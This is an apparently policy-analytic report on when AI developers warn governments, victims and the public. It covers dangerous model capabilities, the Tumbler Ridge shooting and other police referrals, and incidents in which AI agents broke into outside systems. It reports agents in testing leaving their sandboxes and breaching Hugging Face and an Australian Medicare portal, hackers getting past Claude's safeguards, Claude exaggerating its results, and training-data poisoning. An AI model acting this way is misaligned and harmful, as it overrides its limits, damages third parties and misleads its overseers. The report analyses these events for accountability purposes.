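Other capabilities cannot be patched like faulty code. If a model can explain how to make a toxin, human biology cannot be updated to resist it. The developer can train the model to refuse or add filters, but users may get around both, and another developer's model may acquire the same ability within months. Defenders then have to find other ways to make an attack harder to carry out or less harmful. They could, for example, ask suppliers to check orders for certain chemicals or help hospitals stock an antidote.

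An outsider who finds a software flaw usually tells the maker, who can fix it. With a dangerous capability, the maker is often the one who finds it, and many of the people who must act have no connection with the model. There may also be no natural date for telling the public, since a response to a toxin could take years and the details might never become safe to publish. The clearing house therefore serves mainly to give defenders more time, rather than to get a model fixed.

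### The channels in use

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its member companies had signed an agreement to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Wang and colleagues list six members (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon), so the agreement did not cover every large developer. It is also voluntary. Because the exchanges are confidential, outsiders cannot tell how many warnings members have exchanged or how quickly they acted on them.

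In October 2024 Anthropic said it was developing a rapid process for sharing intelligence with "relevant partners" about ways around its safeguards. The statement still appears in Anthropic's policy history (Anthropic, 2026), which calls these plans non-binding and does not name the partners.

Government testers can find a danger themselves instead of waiting for a company to report it. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before release, and in 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These tests depend on the developer's cooperation, so officials may never examine a model that a company uses only internally.

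A 2023 US executive order required companies that trained models with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the government about their plans and the results of their safety tests. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that even while the order was in force, companies did not have to run particular tests or report that particular capabilities had emerged.

The planned American channel is an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. Similar centres already let banks, power companies and other industries exchange warnings about cyberattacks. The White House called for an AI centre in July 2025. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, still list it as something the government should establish through the Department of Homeland Security.

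They want information to pass in both directions between developers and national security agencies. One of their main concerns is that an attacker will plant malicious text where a developer will collect it as training data. They cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant hidden behaviour in models of several sizes. A developer could easily miss 250 documents among billions, but an intelligence agency might learn of the plan by watching the attacker. Developers would have a reason to take part in such a centre because they would receive warnings as well as send them. The centre would be less useful to a small hospital or a foreign government unless somebody passed the warnings on.

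### An espionage campaign that used Claude

Developers have given several important warnings that they had not clearly promised to give. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It called the group GTG-1002 and said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. A few of the attacks succeeded. According to Anthropic, Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in for a few important decisions.

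Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it closed accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. At least some recipients were therefore told within days, but the public waited about two months, until Anthropic published its report on 13 November. Delaying publication can be justified if publishing early would let the hackers hide their tracks, but this delay also left other possible targets unaware of the method.

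The private warnings were probably the most useful. An organisation that learns hackers have been in its network can search its logs, change passwords and cut off their access. The public report helped other defenders less. Security researchers complained that it lacked the technical traces, such as internet addresses and fingerprints of malicious files, that companies normally use to check for the same intruder.

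Critics also saw the report as advertising, because it made Claude look capable of carrying out most of a spying operation. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, suggested that its purpose was to frighten people into regulating open models out of existence. But Anthropic also acknowledged unflattering details, including that a hostile group had got round its safeguards and that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. A company can benefit commercially from a true warning, so the criticism does not show that the attack was invented or trivial. It is still a reason for Anthropic to let outside experts check the evidence, particularly for the 80 to 90 per cent figure, which rests on the company's own analysis.

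### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It withheld the model from the public and gave access to about a dozen partners, among them Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, and to dozens of other organisations that build or maintain important software.

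These recipients could do more with the warning than the audience of a typical public announcement because they received the model itself. They could use it to find and repair flaws in their own software before others had similar tools. Although the capability itself could not be patched, many of the flaws it exposed were. The benefit then depended on how quickly users installed the updates, since a hospital that takes six months to install one remains exposed in the meantime.

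The arrangement also let a private company decide who would prepare first. A water company or a small software project outside the group had to wait for others to find and repair flaws on its behalf. A government clearing house could make the same choice with clearer accountability to the public, but might act more slowly.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy would have required the company to notify the US government about a model this capable. It also stated that the company would "likely" share details of its evaluations with the government if a model had only a limited release. The rewritten policy, in force by April 2026, gave the company more freedom to decide when to warn officials and what to tell them. Anthropic said it had discussed the model's hacking abilities with US officials, so they did get a warning.

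Anthropic gave up sales to the general public, at least for a time, and let outside engineers check its claims on their own software. Critics called this marketing too, since a model too dangerous to sell sounds impressive. But a company that only wanted publicity could have made the same claims and still sold the model.

### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI warned about Astra much more quickly. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in the model, which it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. "Critical" is the higher of the two danger levels in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* and applies to capabilities that could create "unprecedented new pathways to severe harm".

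OpenAI explains in its governance framework that it has sometimes treated models as having crossed a danger threshold without direct evidence, because its tests could not exclude the possibility. This is a sensible precaution, because waiting for proof could mean waiting for an attack. But from the phrase "cannot rule out", readers of the August statement could not tell whether OpenAI thought the chance was 5 per cent or 80 per cent. On 1 September the company settled the question by naming Astra its first model at the Critical level.

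Security teams could use the August announcement to justify working faster. They could install overdue updates, check that their backups worked and arrange extra staff for September. Officials could ask OpenAI for access to the model and for its test results. But the announcement described Astra's abilities only in general terms, so a hospital could not use it to find out which of its systems were vulnerable. The limited release began on 3 September, 27 days after the warning, and many large organisations take longer than that to update their equipment.

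The advertising charge is harder to answer for OpenAI's statement than for Mythos Preview, because the statement told potential customers about a powerful product shortly before its launch and gave outsiders little they could check. But OpenAI also invited closer attention from regulators, and waiting for conclusive test results would have left defenders even less time. OpenAI could have made the warning more useful, without revealing how to carry out an attack, by giving its estimate of the likelihood and naming the kinds of system defenders should update first.

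## Cases of users who talked about violence

A warning about a user exposes one person to the police, unlike a warning about a model's abilities, which can stay general. In the best-documented case, OpenAI decided not to warn the police about a user. About eight months later, that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

### From the ban to the shooting

OpenAI admitted the central facts in a letter of 26 February 2026 from its vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar. Staff then reviewed it to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. They closed the account but did not refer her because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold.

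It is less certain what those staff thought of the danger, because the accounts come from anonymous sources and people suing OpenAI. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Van Rootselaar had described scenes of gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. According to a later Journal report, summarised by the Indian newspaper Mint, some employees saw the messages as a sign of possible real violence and wanted to alert the police, but OpenAI's leaders decided not to. O'Leary's letter does not mention a disagreement. Global News says the magazine Mother Jones has since reported that the messages discussed an attack on a famous shopping mall. If so, she had named a target in June, though not the one she attacked.

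Van Rootselaar got round the ban by opening a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it did not detect her. The company found the second account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger half-brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. Another 27 people were hurt.

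The next day, a provincial official met OpenAI to discuss a possible Canadian office, a meeting they had arranged weeks earlier. On 12 February the company asked the province for a contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which was investigating. According to a provincial statement quoted in Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (2026), OpenAI did not tell anyone in the government that it might hold evidence. That may be less damning than it sounds, since the staff discussing an office may not have known about the account, and the police were the right people to tell. OpenAI's need to ask for a contact is more worrying, because if its reviewers had decided to make a referral in June, they might have lost time finding someone to send it to.

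In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. Canadian ministers disagreed about what had gone wrong. Marc Miller, the culture minister, called it "fundamentally a human error", since software had flagged the account and people had chosen not to report it. Solomon complained that the government did not understand "what's in the black box of their enforcement threshold" (Narcity's *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating*). Miller's explanation fits if the reviewers misapplied OpenAI's rule, but they may have applied it correctly, in which case the rule was at fault.

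### How OpenAI changed its standard

In June 2025, OpenAI made a referral only if it saw a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, meaning there was reason to think the user might really cause the harm, and soon. A threat to burn an empty car would not have qualified, nor would a serious danger to people that was not imminent.

The imminence requirement keeps the police away from people whose anger will pass, and it resembles the emergency exception in American privacy law. But it works badly for attacks that people think about for months. Even a reviewer who knew in June that Van Rootselaar would attack the following February would have struggled to call the danger imminent.

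O'Leary's letter also refers to imminent "planning", which is narrower than imminent risk, because a dangerous person may never write a plan down. OpenAI dealt with this problem by adopting its current, more flexible criteria, which do not require a stated target, means and timing. It did so after consulting experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement several months before the letter. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account to the police if it discovered the account today.

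The letter implies that at least some of this change came before the shooting, but gives no exact date. It does not mention OpenAI reviewing accounts it had already banned. If the company had applied the looser criteria to everyone it had banned for violence in the previous year, reviewers might have seen Van Rootselaar's messages again while she was still alive. A developer that lowers its reporting threshold should routinely recheck earlier bans, because a decision not to report that was right under the old criteria may be wrong under the new ones.

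OpenAI also promised to set up a direct contact with Canadian police, get better at recognising banned users who return, and periodically check its automated detection thresholds. These checks could matter as much as the referral criteria, since reviewers normally see only the conversations that the software flags.

In its public statement of April 2026, OpenAI kept the words "imminent and credible" but omitted "serious physical" before "harm to others". The omission could widen the standard to cover more cases, such as sustained harassment, or it could just be looser drafting.

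The changes announced in October would let OpenAI intervene without calling the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation in which someone fixates on seriously harming another person, and OpenAI may temporarily pause a user's account if this happens repeatedly. Previously, a reviewer who was worried but unsure had few options between leaving the account open and banning the user.

### From 30 referrals a year to 200 in a quarter

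Before these changes, OpenAI typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year to the police, according to the Journal's sources. *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, which OpenAI published on 30 October 2026, reported over 200 referrals from July to September. That rate would mean at least 800 referrals a year, 27 to 53 times as many as before.

Part of the increase must come from the looser criteria, but more users, better detection and greater caution after February could also have contributed. The two figures may also count different things. Anonymous insiders gave the older figure, and OpenAI gave the newer one. OpenAI has not said whether, for example, it counts a case sent to two police forces once or twice.

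Brian Fishman, who heads strategic risk policy at OpenAI, gave evidence in November to the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry set up after a teenager murdered three girls at a dance class in 2024. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* says that the 200 referrals concerned credible and imminent attack planning. If so, OpenAI has kept the wording of its old standard but applies it very differently, since the number of people about to attack someone is unlikely to have grown so much in a year. But HeadTopics is a news aggregator that gives the wrong month for the Tumbler Ridge shooting, so its wording may be unreliable.

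We can't tell from the count alone whether the new approach works better. Suppose police find weapons or a written plan in 40 of 200 cases in one quarter. In another, they find them in two cases and visit 198 people who were joking, writing stories or letting off steam. OpenAI would report the same total for both quarters. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the October post does not break the figure down by outcome or place. The post links to two news stories as examples of referrals that made a difference, but OpenAI is unlikely to have chosen a false positive as an example.

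Even data on outcomes would need careful interpretation, because when police visit someone and no attack follows, they may have prevented one or the person may never have intended one. Charges, seized weapons and written plans are better evidence, but OpenAI would have to get that information from the police, who may not share it. OpenAI's first Community Safety Report will cover the second half of 2026 and include "relevant data". OpenAI could make the report much more useful by giving the number of referrals in each country, how many of their outcomes it knows, and what those outcomes were.

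### Two teenagers and a meeting about ten cases

OpenAI's staff disagreed about more than one account. At a meeting in the summer of 2025, people from investigations, operations, product policy and the legal department went through about ten cases to work out when to make referrals. Investigators wanted to notify the police far more often. The legal team argued for more privacy, reportedly in line with Altman's views. OpenAI has defended its caution by saying that police who turn up unannounced can distress a young person and their family.

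Mint reported that OpenAI told the police about a Tennessee pupil whose conversations with ChatGPT looked like plans for a school shooting. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the authorities about a Texas teenager who spent hours role-playing an attack on his own school with ChatGPT. He had uploaded pictures of himself with a gun, a map of the school and photographs of pupils he wanted to imagine killing. Employees know of no violence by him since.

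The difference seems to have been that one student was planning and the other was fantasising. That distinction is reasonable when the people and town in a story are invented, but much weaker when the school, the pupils and the gun are real. The Texas teenager's family or school might have wanted to know even if he never meant to hurt anyone. He apparently hasn't hurt anyone, but that isn't enough to show that OpenAI was right to stay silent. If one in fifty teenagers who behaved like this went on to attack someone, silence would still look harmless in the other 49 cases.

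### A victim who warned the developer

The complaint in the San Francisco stalking case, where a judge temporarily made OpenAI keep a man's account locked, alleges a different failure. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) quotes it at length. The account below is the plaintiff's, and no court has tested it.

In August 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a 53-year-old entrepreneur for activity related to mass-casualty weapons and deactivated his account. A member of the safety team reviewed the account the next day, decided that the deactivation was a mistake and restored his access. The account contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and the names of people he was stalking, but OpenAI did not warn any of them.

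On 13 November his former girlfriend told OpenAI that he was her stalker and was using ChatGPT to produce humiliating psychological reports about her, which he sent to other people. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and promised appropriate action, but never followed up. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial.

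If this account is right, OpenAI could have acted in November without predicting violence, because the woman had identified herself and the man and described harassment that was already happening. She did not need a warning about him, but OpenAI could have helped her by restricting his account, keeping the records and telling the police what it knew.

The case also suggests that human review may not always make automated flags safer. Reviewers are partly there to catch false positives, so they should sometimes overrule the software. But a reviewer who sees only the messages may restore a dangerous person's account. If someone named in those messages complains, a different reviewer should reexamine the decision.

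### Anthropic's referrals

On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle, and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday and banned him. He said he had been joking, and by 4 September police had not arrested him. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) takes these details from The San Francisco Standard, a local news site.

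The notification delay was almost four days. That is a long time if Anthropic thought an armed man might come to its offices, but its software may not have flagged him until Monday. Outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers were slow without knowing at least when he was flagged. Brinsa complains that Anthropic's policies cover what the company may do but not who decides, how quickly, or by what threshold.

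About six weeks later Anthropic reported the Florida woman who wrote about shooting up a sheriff's office. Both users named a target, mentioned a new gun and later denied being serious. Yet she faces a felony charge, and he had not been charged when the Standard published its story. The developer made the same choice in both cases, but what happened to the users depended on the police, the prosecutors and state law. A reviewer therefore cannot know in advance how much harm a false positive will do.

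Anthropic was also the target in the San Francisco case and in the November case in South Korea. A company has good reason to call the police about a threat to its own staff, even without a special policy. The Florida case is therefore better evidence of how Anthropic treats threats against other people, but the target there was a police agency. None of these cases shows how Anthropic would respond if a user threatened his former wife.

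### What the California lawsuits argue

Families of the Tumbler Ridge victims filed seven lawsuits in April 2026, and survivors filed 30 more in early September, according to The New York Times (2026). British Columbia sued on 21 September. The local school district has also sued, and by November there were 41 suits.

The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligence for not telling the police in June 2025. The families' first suits also alleged wrongful death and aiding and abetting the shooting. Other allegations concern what ChatGPT wrote, including its responses to Van Rootselaar's violent fantasies and mental health problems. Western Standard's *BC NDP government retains counsel to pursue legal action against OpenAI* reported in July that the province wants help with the cost of rebuilding the community, including a new school.

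OpenAI answered on 18 November, a date confirmed by Field (2026), in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*. Its defences apply to different parts of the plaintiffs' case:

| Defence | Claim it would mainly defeat |
|---|---|
| OpenAI is not a psychotherapist and had no duty to tell the police | That OpenAI should have reported her in June 2025 |
| The First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots | That ChatGPT's replies encouraged or helped her |
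| ChatGPT is a "dynamic online service", not a product | That OpenAI sold something with a defective design |

The free-speech defence is a poor answer to the claim about the police, because the plaintiffs object to OpenAI's silence and not to anything ChatGPT wrote. OpenAI could argue that people would speak less freely if developers had a duty to report them, but that supports a narrow duty and does not obviously rule out every duty. But if the judge accepts that OpenAI had no duty to report, it may not matter for the police claim how alarmed the reviewers were.

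OpenAI also relies on the chat records, which it says show that Van Rootselaar's average use fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November, Infobae reports. This may mean that ChatGPT mattered less to her in the months before the attack, but she had not necessarily become less dangerous. OpenAI also says that she never mentioned the school. That matters less for the claim about the police, because they could have visited her at home without knowing where she might attack.

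In another case, a woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (Curley, 2026) reports that the company denies it had a duty to warn and says it could not have known what the gunman planned. It would be harder for OpenAI to claim ignorance over Tumbler Ridge, because its staff had read the messages and banned the user.

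OpenAI wants courts in British Columbia to hear the Tumbler Ridge cases, arguing that a Californian court cannot compel police officers, mental-health workers and school officials in the province to testify (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). This is a serious argument, since those witnesses know most about whether a warning would have helped. But the people who decided not to give one work for a company based in California. While OpenAI was stressing British Columbia's interest in understanding the shooting, it refused to give the province Van Rootselaar's chat history, according to the province's attorney general (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026).

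### The order to unseal the conversations

OpenAI also asked to keep that chat history out of the public court file, and Judge Corley rejected most of the request on 3 December. US court records are normally open, so the company had to give specific and compelling reasons for secrecy, and she found that it had not done so. She called a "blanket" request particularly inappropriate because the press had already reported many of the conversations.

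OpenAI had argued that publication could interfere with the RCMP's investigation and had cited British Columbia's privacy law. The judge replied that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that the province opposed it, CityNews reported. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act covered messages from the account Van Rootselaar opened after the ban.

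She allowed the parties to black out some names and instructions for making weapons. She refused to remove possible sexual content involving a minor, because ChatGPT's replies to a user who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems are "a central issue in these cases". Global News reported that the unsealing would happen on 8 December, nine days before the hearing on whether to move the cases to Canada.

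The logs should let outsiders check whether Van Rootselaar wrote about a real target in June 2025 and how ChatGPT replied. The plaintiffs will need internal documents and testimony to establish what the reviewers knew about her beyond the messages, how they applied the standard and who overruled whom.

### Whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the attack

A report could have prevented the shooting only if four things had followed. The Canadian police would have had to identify the user, take the report seriously enough to visit, and have lawful grounds to do something useful, such as getting her into treatment or removing guns from the house. The effect would then have had to last until February. Suppose, for illustration, that the chances of these steps were 90, 70, 40 and 50 per cent, each given the earlier ones. The chance of all four would be 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5, or about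 one in eight.

In a negligence suit, a plaintiff usually has to show that the harm would probably not have happened if the defendant had taken care. A one-in-eight chance that a call would have prevented the attack would fall well short of that standard. But for somebody who knew that the attack was coming, a one-in-eight chance of saving eight lives would easily have justified a phone call, because it would have saved one life on average. The families could therefore lose on causation even if OpenAI should have made the call. In June, nobody knew that she would attack, so the reviewers also had to consider the chance that there was nothing to prevent.

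Castanet reported that police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns. Those visits did not stop the attack, so one more might have changed nothing. But a report that someone had been describing shootings for days would have given police different information from a family's call about a mental health crisis. Officers who had both might have asked about guns and taken the answers more seriously. They might also have connected the messages with a simulated mall massacre that she reportedly made on the gaming platform Roblox, if the simulation existed by then.

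How much a report from OpenAI could have helped depends largely on what the police had already done and which guns she could reach. Western Standard mentions unanswered questions about the police's earlier dealings with the family over mental health and firearms. The RCMP was still completing its firearms assessments in July, and a coroner's inquest is due to follow. If the inquest finds that officers could lawfully have removed the guns she later used, a report in June would look much more valuable than if she obtained them in January. Police mistakes would not excuse OpenAI, since a death can have several causes, but they would give less reason to think that officers would have acted well on another warning.

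Telling Van Rootselaar's mother, who lived with her and became one of the victims, might also have helped, perhaps more than telling the police. OpenAI did not yet alert parents with linked accounts in June 2025, and her mother might have dismissed a warning or not known what to do with it. But her mother could have acted on less suspicion than the police could, for instance by locking up a gun or calling a doctor.

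### Why the signal looks clearer now

Anyone who reads the June messages today knows that the user went on to kill eight people, but the reviewers saw only one alarming account among others. The Texas teenager's case helps show how much this hindsight matters. He has hurt nobody, as far as anyone at OpenAI knows. Yet a person shown public descriptions of both users in July 2025 might well have picked him as the more dangerous, because he had uploaded a map of his own school and pictures of himself with a gun.

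If the Journal's sources are right, the criticism of OpenAI is not only hindsight, because some employees wanted to call the police at the time, when they knew no more than the leaders who overruled them. But how far their judgment counts against OpenAI depends on how often they asked for a referral. Being right about one user would mean much more if an investigator had picked out two in a year than if they had wanted to report hundreds, since they would then eventually have been right about someone. The investigators reportedly wanted far more referrals than the company made, but nobody has published a list of the users they wanted to refer.

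O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now refer the June account has a similar weakness, because the company made it after the shooting, when it could hardly have said anything else. It would be more useful to know how many other users OpenAI would refer under the same criteria.

### Sorting the cases by what followed

The table sorts the cases by whether the developer told the police beforehand and whether violence is known to have followed.

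| | Violence followed | No known violence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer told the police | – | Student in Tennessee; man in San Francisco; woman in Florida; man in South Korea |
| Developer did not tell the police | Tumbler Ridge; Florida State University; stalking in California (alleged) | Teenager in Texas |

None of the reported users is known to have attacked anyone, but this doesn't show that referrals work, because most people who write about violence never attack anyone, whether or not they are reported. Users who were not reported and did no harm must be by far the largest group, yet only one of them appears here, and the public knows about him only because somebody at OpenAI talked to a journalist.

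The Southport Inquiry considered a list, with the same gap, of more than 30 mass-casualty cases in which attackers had used AI. The cases involved eleven different models and over 70 deaths. Fishman said that the number of cases was not surprising because ChatGPT is by far the most widely used chatbot. He was right that a popular product will appear often on such a list even if its users are no more dangerous than anyone else's. But popularity cannot explain a finding that the think tank Tech Against Terrorism put to the inquiry: ChatGPT refused 48 per cent of requests for information on launching terrorist attacks, compared with 80 per cent for other models. Such tests can compare how models respond to dangerous requests, but they don't measure how well developers choose whom to report.

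Cases that ended badly are still useful for finding faults in a procedure. One banned user returning unnoticed is enough to show that a company should improve its checks, and a search for a police contact after a massacre shows that it should have had the number already. Fixing these faults takes little effort and brings few extra users to the attention of the police. The harm from a lower reporting threshold, however, depends mostly on harmless users, whom the table leaves out. Asked in April about regulating after Tumbler Ridge, Solomon said, "Hard cases make bad laws," though Canada has since drafted Bill C-34.

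OpenAI could use its own files to estimate how many people the new criteria would refer to the police. It could take 500 accounts that it flagged for violence in 2025, including Van Rootselaar's, and have reviewers apply the criteria without knowing what the users did afterwards. If the reviewers referred her and ten others, the criteria would have identified her with only a few extra police visits. If they referred her and 300 others, OpenAI could have caught her only by sending the police to hundreds of people, most of whom would probably never have hurt anyone.

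## Cases of AI agents that broke into outside systems

When a developer's own agents break into another organisation's computers, the break-in has already happened and logs usually record it, so the developer doesn't have to predict what a user might do. The developer also can't rely much on the rule that nobody has to rescue a stranger, because its own model did the damage. The argument is mostly about how long the developer took to notice the break-in and then to tell anyone.

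Notification delay counts only the time after a developer discovers a break-in. To shorten it, a developer needs a reporting deadline, a list of people to call, and staff who may call them before the investigation is over. Late discovery requires better monitoring instead, because the deadline starts only once the developer knows about the break-in.

### Seven incidents in 2026

In these incidents, models in training or testing reached systems nobody had meant them to enter. The developer's name is in brackets.

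| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Warning to the victim | Warning to a government | Warning to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July, after an alert on 19 July | 20 July, but the victim already knew of the attack | By 16 July, from Hugging Face; from OpenAI, unknown | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September, as the victim is a government agency | 23 September, from Australia's prime minister |
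| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July |
| Website attacked in a test by Irregular (OpenAI) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 4 August |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 4 September, from outside researchers |
| Test by Irregular (Meta) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Test by Irregular (Google) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

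Only the first two rows have enough dates to distinguish late discovery from late warning. Anthropic's disclosure concerned badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). If a break-in happened at the start of April, the company announced it four months later. Without the discovery date, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic took a long time to notice the break-ins or delayed disclosing them.

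### Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access before OpenAI realised what the agents had done. In a commentary on the attack, Dubach dates the cut-off to 13 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, when it did not yet know who was responsible, and said it had gone to the police.

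The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate strange activity on its internal network. On 20 July the two companies compared findings and realised that they were probably investigating the same attack. These dates come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

OpenAI discovered the attack nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later. The intrusion had ended a week earlier, so the warning could not stop it, but Hugging Face learned who had taken its data and that the intruder was not a criminal gang likely to sell it.

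The warning may have mattered more to the owners of other services, who might never have noticed the agents' activity without it. In an update of 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and that it would continue to notify the services' owners directly. The account holders would still depend on the services to tell them.

OpenAI could have found the problem much earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the August report describes signals that the company missed or did not act on. An internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July security staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system. They made repairs,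 and the tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the agents entered Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes part of this failure to poor communication, which left the leaders who handled the July alarm unaware of the significance of what the other team had seen in May. Textron's lawyer apparently made a similar mistake over the golf cars. A duty to warn outsiders would not have fixed the problem, because the people who would have given the warning lacked the information.

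Agents had also used Hugging Face accounts without permission in May, during separate research. If OpenAI had noticed this and told Hugging Face, Hugging Face could have blocked the agents from those accounts and watched for similar activity. OpenAI has found no evidence that the May activity was connected to the July attack, so a warning might not have prevented the attack. But Hugging Face would have had more than six weeks' notice that OpenAI's agents were misusing its service.

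### The Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent working on a question about medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

OpenAI gave its warning on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, with both dates in Australian time. The agent got in between four and five in the morning on 19 June, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. News reports usually give the American date for the break-in, 18 June, and the Australian date for the warning, which makes the gap appear to be 84 days.

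The 83 days include both the time taken to discover the breach and the delay in giving warning. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after searching the logs of billions of past test and training runs. Discovery therefore took at most 54 days, and the warning took at least another 29. The delay in warning may have been longer, because the team could have found the breach a few days before recording it.

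OpenAI published its long technical report on Hugging Face on 26 August, two weeks after it had recorded the Medicare breach and 15 days before it told Services Australia. New York has chosen a 72-hour deadline for the incidents its law covers. If that deadline had applied here, it would have cut the 29-day delay in warning Services Australia by 26 days, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach.

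OpenAI emailed its warning at 2.42 on a Thursday morning to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed it until Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later. Staff began testing the claim on Monday and confirmed on Tuesday that the portal had a flaw. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email. A telephone call might have shortened the delay after the warning was sent, but better monitoring at OpenAI would not have.

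Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September, almost two weeks after his officials learned of it. The messages show government staff worrying that OpenAI might announce it before they were ready, so part of the delay was the government's choice. That choice may have been reasonable while technicians were still fixing the flaw, since an announcement could have drawn other intruders to the same portal.

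### "Better to inform"

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at the start of his evidence to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Sam Altman had declined to appear. Kwon said the company's response "was not good enough". He said it had waited to speak to the affected organisations because it wanted to understand more of the facts first and because the situation was new. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information".

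A developer may be justified in waiting briefly for more facts, because reporting a break-in at the wrong agency, or one that never happened, wastes the time of people handling real attacks. But Services Australia could check this claim itself, and it confirmed the flaw within five days of the email. To start checking, it needed only the name of the portal, the date and a rough description of what the agent had done.

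The argument from novelty is even weaker, because three weeks before OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach, it had told Hugging Face about a much more complicated attack. It did so on the day it found the connection, when it knew far less than it published in August. The flaw behind the Medicare breach was still there in September, and somebody else could have used it, though the breach may have seemed less urgent because it was two months old and had exposed no personal records.

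Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* records Albanese's complaint that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was unacceptable. According to the tabled timeline, work to secure the portal was under way four days after the email. At the same pace, a warning on 12 August would have had that work under way by 16 August instead of 14 September. Albanese said there was no sign of a wider breach of the agency's network, so the delay may have done no harm, but neither OpenAI nor the government could have known that in August.

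Kwon said OpenAI would now notify affected organisations immediately and send them regular updates. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company would tell the Australian authorities within days or sooner. Both companies said they would welcome mandatory reporting, which the government is considering.

Outsiders can check such promises only if they know when the developer discovered the event. In this case, the date became public because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the government's documents. A developer could include the date of discovery in every notice. This would add a line to the email and let the recipient see how long the developer had waited.

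### Incidents that nobody has found

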